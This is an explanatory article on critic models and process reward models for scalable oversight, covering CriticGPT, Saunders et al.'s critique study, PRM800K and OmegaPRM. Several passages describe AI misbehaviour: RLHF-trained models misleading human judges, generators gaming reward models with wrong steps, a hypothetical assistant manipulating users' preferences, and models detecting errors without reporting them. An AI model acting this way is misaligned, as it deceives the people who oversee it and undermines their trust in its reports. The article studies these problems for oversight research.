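# Critic models that locate errors in AI outputs, and how their training data is collected

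## Why it helps to know where an answer goes wrong

A critic model is an AI model that takes a question and another model's answer, and reports what is wrong with the answer and where. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. Most generators today are large language models, which produce text a piece at a time. One answer can run to pages of algebra or hundreds of lines of code, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Researchers build critics hoping to help people supervise work they could not check alone.

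Some critics write comments in ordinary language. Another kind of model, the process reward model (PRM), estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, a critic that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, an algorithm that produces labels for the steps of solutions. Despite its name, OmegaPRM is not a PRM, nor is it a critic, but its labels can be used to train a PRM.

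### Training from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The model produces answers and people rate them, often by picking the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This works because, as McAleese and colleagues note, a person can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one.

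Training pushes the model towards answers that raters approve of, and those are the correct answers only while raters can tell correct from incorrect. When they can't, the model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. People approved of the models' output more often after the training, although it was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%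 in one of the story settings, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the ICLR conference's blog, reports serious faults in the code behind those figures. The training program had cut the stories so short that in roughly 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound persuasive but has little chance of learning to be right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed this in one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, though they did not repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened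 in products trained on user feedback. So the incentive is real, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to its size in ordinary RLHF.

### Finding an error and checking one

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI outputs that are too difficult or too long for them to check unaided. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and answer only yes or no, for each law on a list, to whether the company broke it. To check these answers, an expert would have to read the records, which would yield a single training label.

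Locating errors in difficult mathematics can take experts a long time. For the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked every step in 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad-level problems. Marking the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution and sixteen minutes per step.

Critics are built in the hope that most of the effort in checking an answer goes into finding the errors. Saunders and colleagues give an example from programming, where they assume that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A case from the CriticGPT work shows why that is plausible. A program was supposed to open files only inside the directory "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path started with that name. Many readers would miss the flaw. The critic pointed out that someone could get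 around the check by giving another directory a similar name. A reader can confirm this in seconds, since "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the distinction in psychology between recalling a thing and recognising it, and the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. In one of Saunders and colleagues' synthetic tasks, for example, the generator must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A critique names one clause that fails, and the checker only has to read that clause.

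This doesn't always hold. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one of them can be easier than deciding whether a borderline answer is correct. This affects the critic, which has to search for the errors, more than the person who reads its comments. Omissions are a worse problem for that person. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given item from listing every item that belongs, and finds that when models write such lists, their errors are mostly omissions, which reviewers have trouble noticing. The same holds for critiques, since a person can check each error a critic claims but gets no help with the errors it misses.

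### One solution with a wrong third step

The following example illustrates the main terms, using a problem from the labelling screen in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) and an invented faulty solution. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator?

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
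2. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. Expanding gives 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7.

The correct answer is 14. In step 3 the solution fails to multiply the 7 by 2.

The supervision that takes the least effort to collect is a right/wrong mark on the final answer. If a solution gives 7 and the reference answer is 14, a program marks the solution wrong. A model trained on many such marks is an outcome reward model, or ORM. It reads a whole solution and gives one probability that the solution is correct. (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any model that scores a complete response, including the usual reward model in RLHF.) Outcome marks take almost no effort to collect where an automatic check exists, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short-form mathematics, executable code and constraint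 puzzles as examples. Fully open-ended writing often has neither a unique answer nor a rule for checking one.

Outcome marks can also reward faulty reasoning. Suppose another solution expands step 3 to 5x = 6x + 14, which would give x = −14, but then drops the minus sign and arrives at 14. The program marks it right. Lightman and colleagues call such solutions false positives. Even a deserved "wrong" carries little information, because the ORM has to learn from many examples which part of the solution led to the mark. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" adds little.

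Marking the first error is more informative. Here a person labels steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 wrong, then stops. Lightman and colleagues gathered about 800,000 human step labels, the PRM800K dataset, and trained a PRM on them. After each step, the PRM predicts a label, and the probability it gives to "correct" is the step's score. They had labelers stop at the first error because marking it adds little work. Without a reference answer, a person judging whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway. Stopping there also avoids having to decide how to label later steps that follow correctly from a mistake. If the solution went on to compute the denominator as 3 × 7 − 7 = 14, for example, the arithmetic would be right but the number would still be wrong. Pandit and colleagues, who do label later steps, count everything derived from a mistake as incorrect.

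The third option is a written critique: "Step 3 is wrong. 2 × 7 is 14, so the right-hand side should be 6x − 14." A commenting critic learns to produce critiques like this, which locate the error and give a reason that a human reader can check. The answer doesn't have to be divided into steps, so this approach suits code and essays as well as algebra. Training is harder, though, because somebody has to write good critiques or judge whether the model's critiques are true.

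A program can also label steps if there is a reference answer. It uses rollouts, which are completions that a model samples from a partial solution through to a final answer. If two of three rollouts from the end of step 2 reach the reference answer, 14, the rollout label for step 2 is 2/3, or 0.67. If none of three rollouts from the end of step 3 reaches 14, the label for step 3 is 0, and the drop puts the first error at step 3. OmegaPRM produces such labels in bulk. They measure whether the generator can still reach the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a high label if the generator corrects it later in the rollouts.

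### From step scores to a choice of answer

Locating errors also helps when no person reads the output. A generator that fails once may succeed on another attempt, so it is common to sample many solutions and choose one. Suppose the generator produces five solutions to the fraction problem, three with the answer 7 and two with the answer 14. Majority voting picks the most frequent answer, 7, which is wrong. It uses no reward model, so it cannot correct a mistake that the generator makes often. Best-of-N picks the solution that a reward model scores highest, where N is the number of samples, here five.

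An ORM supplies one score per solution directly. A PRM supplies one per step, and someone must decide how to combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiply:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the PRM's probability for the first step, and so on. Say the faulty solution gets 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and a solution that ends in 14 gets 0.80 for each of its three steps.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
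|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 7 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.171 |
| Ends in 14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.512 |

The second solution scores higher, although the first starts better. A single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score, which is appropriate because each deduction depends on earlier ones. Human labellers stop at the first error, so the PRM learns the probability that each step is correct given that the earlier steps were acceptable. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that every step is correct.

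Multiplying step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36, while three steps at 0.80 give 0.51, even though each step in the longer solution scores higher. Using the lowest step score instead removes this effect, since the longer solution then gets 0.95 and the shorter one 0.80. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, who got 78.2% of test problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. Both rules remain in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the product to PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum to PRMs that output other real-valued scores.

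Another option is weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If the minimum is used as the score, and solutions with the same answer have similar scores, the three solutions ending in 7 contribute 0.20 each, for a total of 0.60. The two ending in 14 total 1.60, so 14 wins. *SCAN* (2025) reports better results from weighted voting than from picking the single solution with the best minimum. Lightman and colleagues had tried weighted voting with their PRM and saw no noticeable gain, so the advantage is not general.

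All these methods need complete solutions, whereas a tree search uses the scores while a solution is still being generated. It treats the question as the root of a tree and each possible next step as a branch. After step 2 of the example, the generator might propose several versions of step 3. If the PRM gives 0.20 to "5x = 6x − 7" and 0.90 to "5x = 6x − 14", the search drops the first and continues from the second. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps statistics on each branch, such as how often it has tried the branch and how the rollouts from it ended. It samples more from branches with favourable statistics while still trying neglected ones. OmegaPRM adapts MCTS to collect labels rather than to answer questions.

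### Recall and precision

A critic can miss real errors or report errors that do not exist. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. For example, if a program contains four errors and a critic makes five claims, three of which each identify a different real error, its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. The other two claims are false and are called hallucinated bugs.

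A critic can easily improve on one measure at the expense of the other. If it objected to every line, it would miss no errors but would be useless. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims their models' critiques made, the more likely they were to catch a given bug, but also the more likely they were to include hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. A PRM has the same trade-off, which depends on the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. With the scores in the table, a threshold of 0.50 flags only the faulty third step, while a threshold of 0.85 also flags every step of the correct solution.

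Low precision wastes the reader's time, and McAleese and colleagues warn that a hallucinated bug can cause a person to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The team could not say which balance is best for training, because finding out would mean repeating the data collection and training at each setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still gives hallucinated problems as the reason critics remain imperfect aids to supervision.

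Low recall is harder to detect than low precision. People can measure precision by checking the claims in a critique, but measuring recall requires a full list of the errors in the answer, and people who could easily write that list would have little need for a critic. One workaround is tampering, in which people insert a known error into an answer and then check whether the critique mentions it.

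## The first models trained to write critiques, 2022

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first major study of trained critics in June 2022, and it already included checking critiques against a known error. They fine-tuned language models to critique topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or a ministry's duties. People have to judge these summaries because no program can check them against a reference answer.

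### One model, several tasks

In one example, the text is a short story about a quiet king who does every job himself, and the question is where the story is set. Its closing words, "Minecraft Steve", reveal that the kingdom is in a video game.

| Task | What the model reads | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | A medieval kingdom |
| Judge the answer | Question, answer | Yes, it has flaws |
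| Critique | Question, answer | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | Question, answer, critique | Yes, it is helpful |
| Refine | Question, answer, critique | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

In a variant of the last task, the model has to improve the answer without seeing a critique. For the two yes/no tasks, the researchers calculated a score by dividing the model's probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the score is 0.75. In the critique task, the model must produce a criticism even when the answer is perfect, and the scores help to decide whether that criticism is worth showing.

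A single model learned all of these tasks. If the critic and the generator were separate models, a missed flaw might only mean that the critic was weaker. Joint training gives them the same abilities, and Saunders and colleagues expected that if the generator "knows about" a mistake, the critic does too.

### Three rounds of data

Most of these tasks take a model's output as their input, so the data had to be collected in rounds. In the first round, paid labellers read a passage, wrote one to eight questions about it and answered them. This produced more than 6,000 topical queries with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and other web pages, mostly news. Labellers usually included one topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the right answer was blank.

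A model trained on these summaries then wrote answers for the second round. Labellers rated and ranked the answers and listed their flaws, one per critique. They graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. They often rewrote the answer to fix its flaws. If a labeller had no criticism of an answer, the researchers counted it as flawless, so the yes/no labels for whether an answer had flaws needed no extra work.

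By the third round the model could write critiques. It produced 8 to 16 for each answer, and labellers marked the helpful ones. Judging a critique takes less effort than writing one, and the final training set for summarisation held nearly three times as many judgements of critiques (41,724) as human critiques (15,277).

The model learned from this data only by imitation. Saunders and colleagues point out that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. McAleese and colleagues later trained their critic with RLHF instead.

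### Helping people find flaws

To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one that a person wrote honestly, and one that the same person wrote to contain a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Six labellers worked on each question, two per summary. In each pair, one worked without help, and the other saw up to eight model critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt any with a click.

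Labellers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who didn't. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and rated those summaries lower on average, at 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones. They spent about the same time on each summary as unassisted labellers. In an earlier trial, labellers found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

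A labeller who reads eight complaints may accept some false ones, so more criticism is not necessarily better. The misleading summaries, an early use of tampering, provided a check. The labellers who wrote them recorded the flaw they had planted and later checked whether other labellers had found it. The other labellers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help, an increase of two thirds, although Saunders and colleagues summarise it as 50%. The writers also judged the other criticisms of their summaries, and considered 71% of those made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without. So the extra criticisms were about as sound as the ones people found alone.

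One of the misleading summaries, about the government of Azerbaijan, contained the claim that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences "by the judges and ministry staff", though the passage gives the ministry no power over judges. The labeller without help complained only about omissions. The labeller with help adopted a model critique that identified the false claim.

The evidence that the model's critiques help people judge the overall quality of an answer is weaker than the evidence that they help people find flaws. The team had first tested whether critiques helped people choose the better of two summaries, treating the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Human critiques improved the choices by a statistically significant amount. The model's critiques gave a small improvement that was within the noise, and the team dropped the experiment because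 it needed too much labelling. In a direct comparison of quality, the model's critiques were also well behind human ones, although labellers found them helpful more often than critiques from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions in general.

Summaries also left little room for critiques to help. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that people understand the task well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. An Alignment Forum post with nearly the same title, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, by someone who used to work with the team, called the study "a promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration. That seems right, because the planted flaws are good evidence that critiques can direct a reader's attention, but the readers could have evaluated the summaries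 without help. Later studies of AI assistance used harder material, such as code.

### Larger models as critics

A better generator makes fewer and subtler mistakes, which should make its answers harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability to see whether the ability to critique would improve enough to offset this. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest model and over 30% for the strongest. Even so, larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which may have given those models a slight advantage, though the researchers thought the effect was minimal. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it holds generally.

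Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. Rewriting with a critique appeared to beat rewriting without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. This takes extra computation, and using a similar amount to generate several rewrites without critiques and keep the best may have worked even better. According to the Alignment Forum post, the rewrites with critiques won only about 60% of comparisons with the original summaries, too small a margin to settle whether the critiques were good.

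### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Similarly, people can easily tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but may struggle to say what distinguishes them. This would be a serious limitation for a critic, because the person it is meant to help needs the explanation.

To look for this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities. The generator (G) writes answers, the discriminator (D) labels an answer as flawed or not (the yes/no task from the table), and the critic (C) writes critiques. (In the CriticGPT work, McAleese and colleagues used discriminators for a narrower job, detecting whether someone had tampered with a program.) The three abilities are hard to compare because they produce different kinds of output, and there is no obvious way to say that a critique is better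 than a yes or no.

Best-of-N puts them on one scale by asking how good an answer each ability can deliver:

- G is the average quality of a single sampled answer.
- D is the average quality when the discriminator picks the best of N answers.
- C is the average quality when critiques decide. The model criticises each of the N answers, a person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the least damaging critique wins.

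The main experiments used N = 2. D − G shows how well the model can recognise its own poor answers, and C − G shows how much its critiques can improve the choice of answer. D − C, which the study calls the CD gap, is meant to capture flaws that the model can detect but does not put into words. If the CD gap were zero on a task and the discriminator were good, people could rely on critiques to reveal the bad answers.

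Addition is the simplest case. One problem was 505,579 + 900,050, and the model answered 1,505,629 instead of 1,405,629. A valid critique names a wrong digit and gives its correct value. Here, it would say that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A program that knows the sum checks the critique in place of a human judge.

Suppose, for illustration, that the generator gets half its sums right and the researchers sample two answers to each. Both answers will be right in a quarter of cases and wrong in another quarter, so the choice between them matters only in the remaining half.

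G = 50%

If the discriminator picks the right answer in 70% of the mixed pairs, then

D = 25% + 0.70 × 50% = 60%

Suppose the critic correctly identifies a wrong digit in 60% of wrong answers. The program confirms the critique, and the right answer wins. In the other 40% of mixed pairs, both critiques are false and a coin toss decides, which is right half the time. Critiques therefore settle 80% of the mixed pairs correctly:

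C = 25% + 0.80 × 50% = 65%

The gap D − C is −5 points, although the critic misses two in five errors. A false criticism of the right answer does no harm, because the program discards it. The critic can therefore guess and have the program identify the good guesses, which is help the discriminator doesn't get.

This is the main reason Saunders and colleagues give for negative gaps, which they found on addition, alphabetical sorting of words and a reading-comprehension task. They suspected that the gaps would turn positive if the model had to judge its own critiques, but did not test this on these tasks. They also think a negative gap need not be an artefact, because writing out a criticism may help the model work out whether the answer is wrong, and producing a critique takes more computation than answering yes or no. When a person can easily check a critique, the advantage from checking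 is also a real benefit of involving a person.

On summaries the gap was positive, meaning that using the discriminator to pick answers gave better results than using critiques, even though a human judge filtered the critiques. When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, they chose better but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. The gap was also positive on the task of satisfying a logical formula.

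Larger models wrote better critiques but did not clearly close the gap between critique and discrimination. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same at every model size. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as models grew, but on reading comprehension it widened. OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority, particularly for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

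It is unclear how much hidden knowledge the gap on summaries represents, because the labellers who decided which summary was better also miss flaws, as the assistance experiment found. A second test avoided this problem by using pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, where the right choice was known in advance. Choosing by the model's yes/no score identified the honest summary more reliably than choosing by the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques the model wrote. But the helpfulness score may favour nitpicks over serious flaws, which would put critiques at a disadvantage.

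A discriminator can also do well without detecting a specific flaw that a critique could describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. A positive gap could therefore mean that the model fails to mention errors it has detected, or that it relies on clues like this one.

Later measurements can blur the distinction between discrimination (D) and critique (C). *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) had models write an analysis of an answer and then a verdict. It scored only the verdict, on the grounds that good analysis and correct conclusions usually go together, so it came closer to measuring D than C.

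*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can detect errors without reporting them. Researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning that models write out before answering, and the models sometimes still reached the correct answer without mentioning an error. The researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied these recoveries. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how well the models detected errors.

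## People mark the first wrong step, 2022 to 2023

While OpenAI was training critics to comment on summaries, a team at DeepMind studied what people add by checking the steps of a math solution when a program can check the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome-based feedback, which covers only the final answer, with process-based feedback, which covers every step. The comparison used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

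### Correct answers reached by wrong steps

The team measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which the solution still contains a wrong step. A program can filter out wrong answers but can't detect these faulty steps, so people had to rate the steps.

One generator learned by imitating complete human-written solutions. The other started from five worked examples and then trained repeatedly on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The generators wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either majority voting or a reward model chose among them.

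| Generator trained on | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions that an ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
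| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of feedback gave similar final-answer error, although one used only a final answer a few characters long and the other used a written solution of several lines. Reasoning error was much higher for the generator that trained on any solution with the right answer, because that training doesn't require the steps to make sense. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12.

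The ORM also reduced reasoning error, which is surprising because it learns only from final answers. It made a prediction after every step, and Uesato and colleagues found that these predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels used to train it. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. That would explain why reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the generator was trained on the solutions the ORM scored highest, instead of on every solution with the right answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

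The reasoning error figures are rough because people found it hard to agree on whether a solution with the right answer contained a subtle mistake. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if either rater's mark were enough. The outcome-trained generator did worse both with and without a reward model, so the direction of the difference is believable, but the gap between 3.5% for the PRM and 4.4% for the ORM is too small to mean much.

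Annotators produced the training data for the process reward model (PRM) by comparing each solution with a reference solution and marking the first major mistake. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that gives incorrect information, or that someone would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The team counted all later steps as incorrect too. To qualify, annotators had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and 21 of 91 candidates did. The team had also asked annotators to correct the mistaken step, but stopped because the task was hard to explain precisely and agreement was hard to measure.

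The researchers collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. This was so little data that they started the PRM from the trained ORM instead of from scratch. The PRM had also learned from final answers, so its results are weak evidence of how well step labels work on their own.

### Collecting PRM800K

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), a much harder problem set (MATH), and far more human labels.

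The study's labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress, and a negative step is wrong or unreasonable. In the main text, a neutral step might be subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. But the labeling instructions define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but doesn't move the solution forward.

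One solution in PRM800K is for a problem about finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps restate the goal and suggest factoring both numbers, and the labeler marked both neutral. The next step says that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeler marked it negative. The neutral label let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat borderline steps. Counting neutral steps as wrong instead of correct lowered the share of test problems solved using the PRM by only 0.8 percentage points.

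Labelers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They didn't see a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

The collection had two phases. In phase 1, the generator proposed several alternatives for each step, and labelers rated them all. If every alternative was bad, labelers could write a step themselves. This was slow, because the alternatives were often repetitive and some solutions continued with reasonable steps that made no progress. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

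In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers worked through each one until they reached a negative step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and gave labelers the highest-scoring of those with a wrong final answer. They called these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Each one must contain a mistake that the PRM did not penalise enough, so the PRM should learn something from a human label. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the data between rounds.

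This selection lowered the share of solutions that ended in the correct answer from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2. Even so, 74.1% of the steps in phase 2 were labeled correct, since a wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first bad one.

Before phase 2, each labeler answered 30 screening questions in which the researchers had already identified the wrong steps. The researchers rejected labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round and removed labelers whose work had become too poor. In total, they collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they discarded the quality-control labels and the steps that labelers couldn't judge, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

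### The case for stopping at the first error

Stopping at the first error saved work and avoided decisions about how to label steps that follow from a mistake. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision easier to interpret, because both kinds of supervision show whether a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a larger information advantage over the ORM.

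The saving in work applies only when people have to judge solutions without a reference answer. On MATH, a program could mark the final answers, so step labels took far more work. Lightman and colleagues were thinking of more complex fields, where they expect answers won't be easy to check.

The drawback is that the labels omit any separate errors after the first. This hardly matters when choosing among solutions, since one error is enough to reject a solution, but someone who wants to repair it needs to know about the others too.

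### Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems held out of the training data. With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem, the PRM picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM. Majority voting solved 69.6%. The PRM was ahead for every number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased.

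A larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution, but also includes more wrong solutions that the reward model might mistakenly score highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse as the sample grew, while the PRM did not. The extra samples helped most on the hardest problems. The generator solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about two in 1,860, and the PRM still gave its top score to a correct solution.

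The PRM also made mistakes. It accepted a wrong count in a problem where Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Both bags start with one ball in each of the same five colours, and the task is to find the probability that they end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways of exchanging balls of the same colour, one per colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten ways, and the answer is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

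The two reward models' training data differed too much for a fair comparison. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of 100 random solutions per problem, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. Training both on the same solutions would have required new human labels, which were too expensive to collect, so the researchers instead used the large PRM to label solutions for training much smaller models.

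"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared three sets of labels for the same solutions. The first set marked each step up to the first error, as judged by a large process reward model (PRM). The second marked a solution correct if the large PRM accepted every step, and the third if its final answer was right. Reward models trained on the step labels were best at choosing correct solutions at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Models trained on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions came second, and those trained on final answers came last.

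The experiment separates two advantages of step labels. The large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, so its verdicts are better than a final-answer check even when they don't locate the error. Locating the error helps further. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the study, Lightman (2023) suggested that much more data might close this remaining gap, since the ORM could eventually learn to locate errors without step labels. The experiment is a good test of how much locating errors helps, but a model produced all the step labels, so it can't show how much human labelers' errors and disagreements would matter.

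The researchers also tested the large reward models on 234 questions from recent AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and 12, which are mathematics competitions. These exams came out after the researchers had compiled the generator's training data. For each question, each method chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
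|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on every exam, including two outside mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition problems. On those problems, the ORM was just four points behind the PRM, or three or four questions. The exams are good evidence that the PRM can handle unfamiliar questions of a similar kind, but they are too small to show how its advantage varies by subject.

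### Reconciling the two studies

DeepMind's team found little difference in final-answer error between process and outcome supervision, while OpenAI's team found a large one. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to how much step-labelled data each team used. In their small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as one trained on many outcome-labelled solutions, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind's team made. As the number of step-labelled solutions grew, process supervision outperformed outcome supervision. OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, has about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's.

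This is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways. DeepMind's problems were easier, and its PRM had started from an ORM, so its study didn't test a small amount of process supervision alone. The small-scale experiment suggests that the size of OpenAI's model wasn't the reason, since small models also benefited from step labels.

The two studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their results don't show how often the PRM chose a solution with the right answer but faulty reasoning. DeepMind's figures are more direct evidence on that question.

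### The claimed safety advantage

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer. If developers reward a model only for outcomes, it may learn any method that gets a good result, including ones they would object to. Rewarding each step encourages the model to reason in ways that people have approved, and should make its reasoning easier to follow.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction. It might learn to influence users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences wouldn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant could still influence them, but its training would no longer encourage it to.

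Safety measures sometimes make a model less capable, which may discourage developers from using them. Researchers call this loss of capability an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues say process supervision has a negative alignment tax because it gave better results than outcome supervision. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limits this claim to mathematics. According to both the study and the announcement, it is unknown how far the results generalise.

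The study didn't test the safety part of the claim. The researchers kept the generator fixed and did no reinforcement learning, so the PRM chose among the generator's solutions but didn't affect how they were written. A generator trained on the PRM's scores might learn to raise them by writing wrong steps that the PRM rates as correct, as in the ball problem. The researchers left it to later work to test whether step scores stay reliable under this kind of training.

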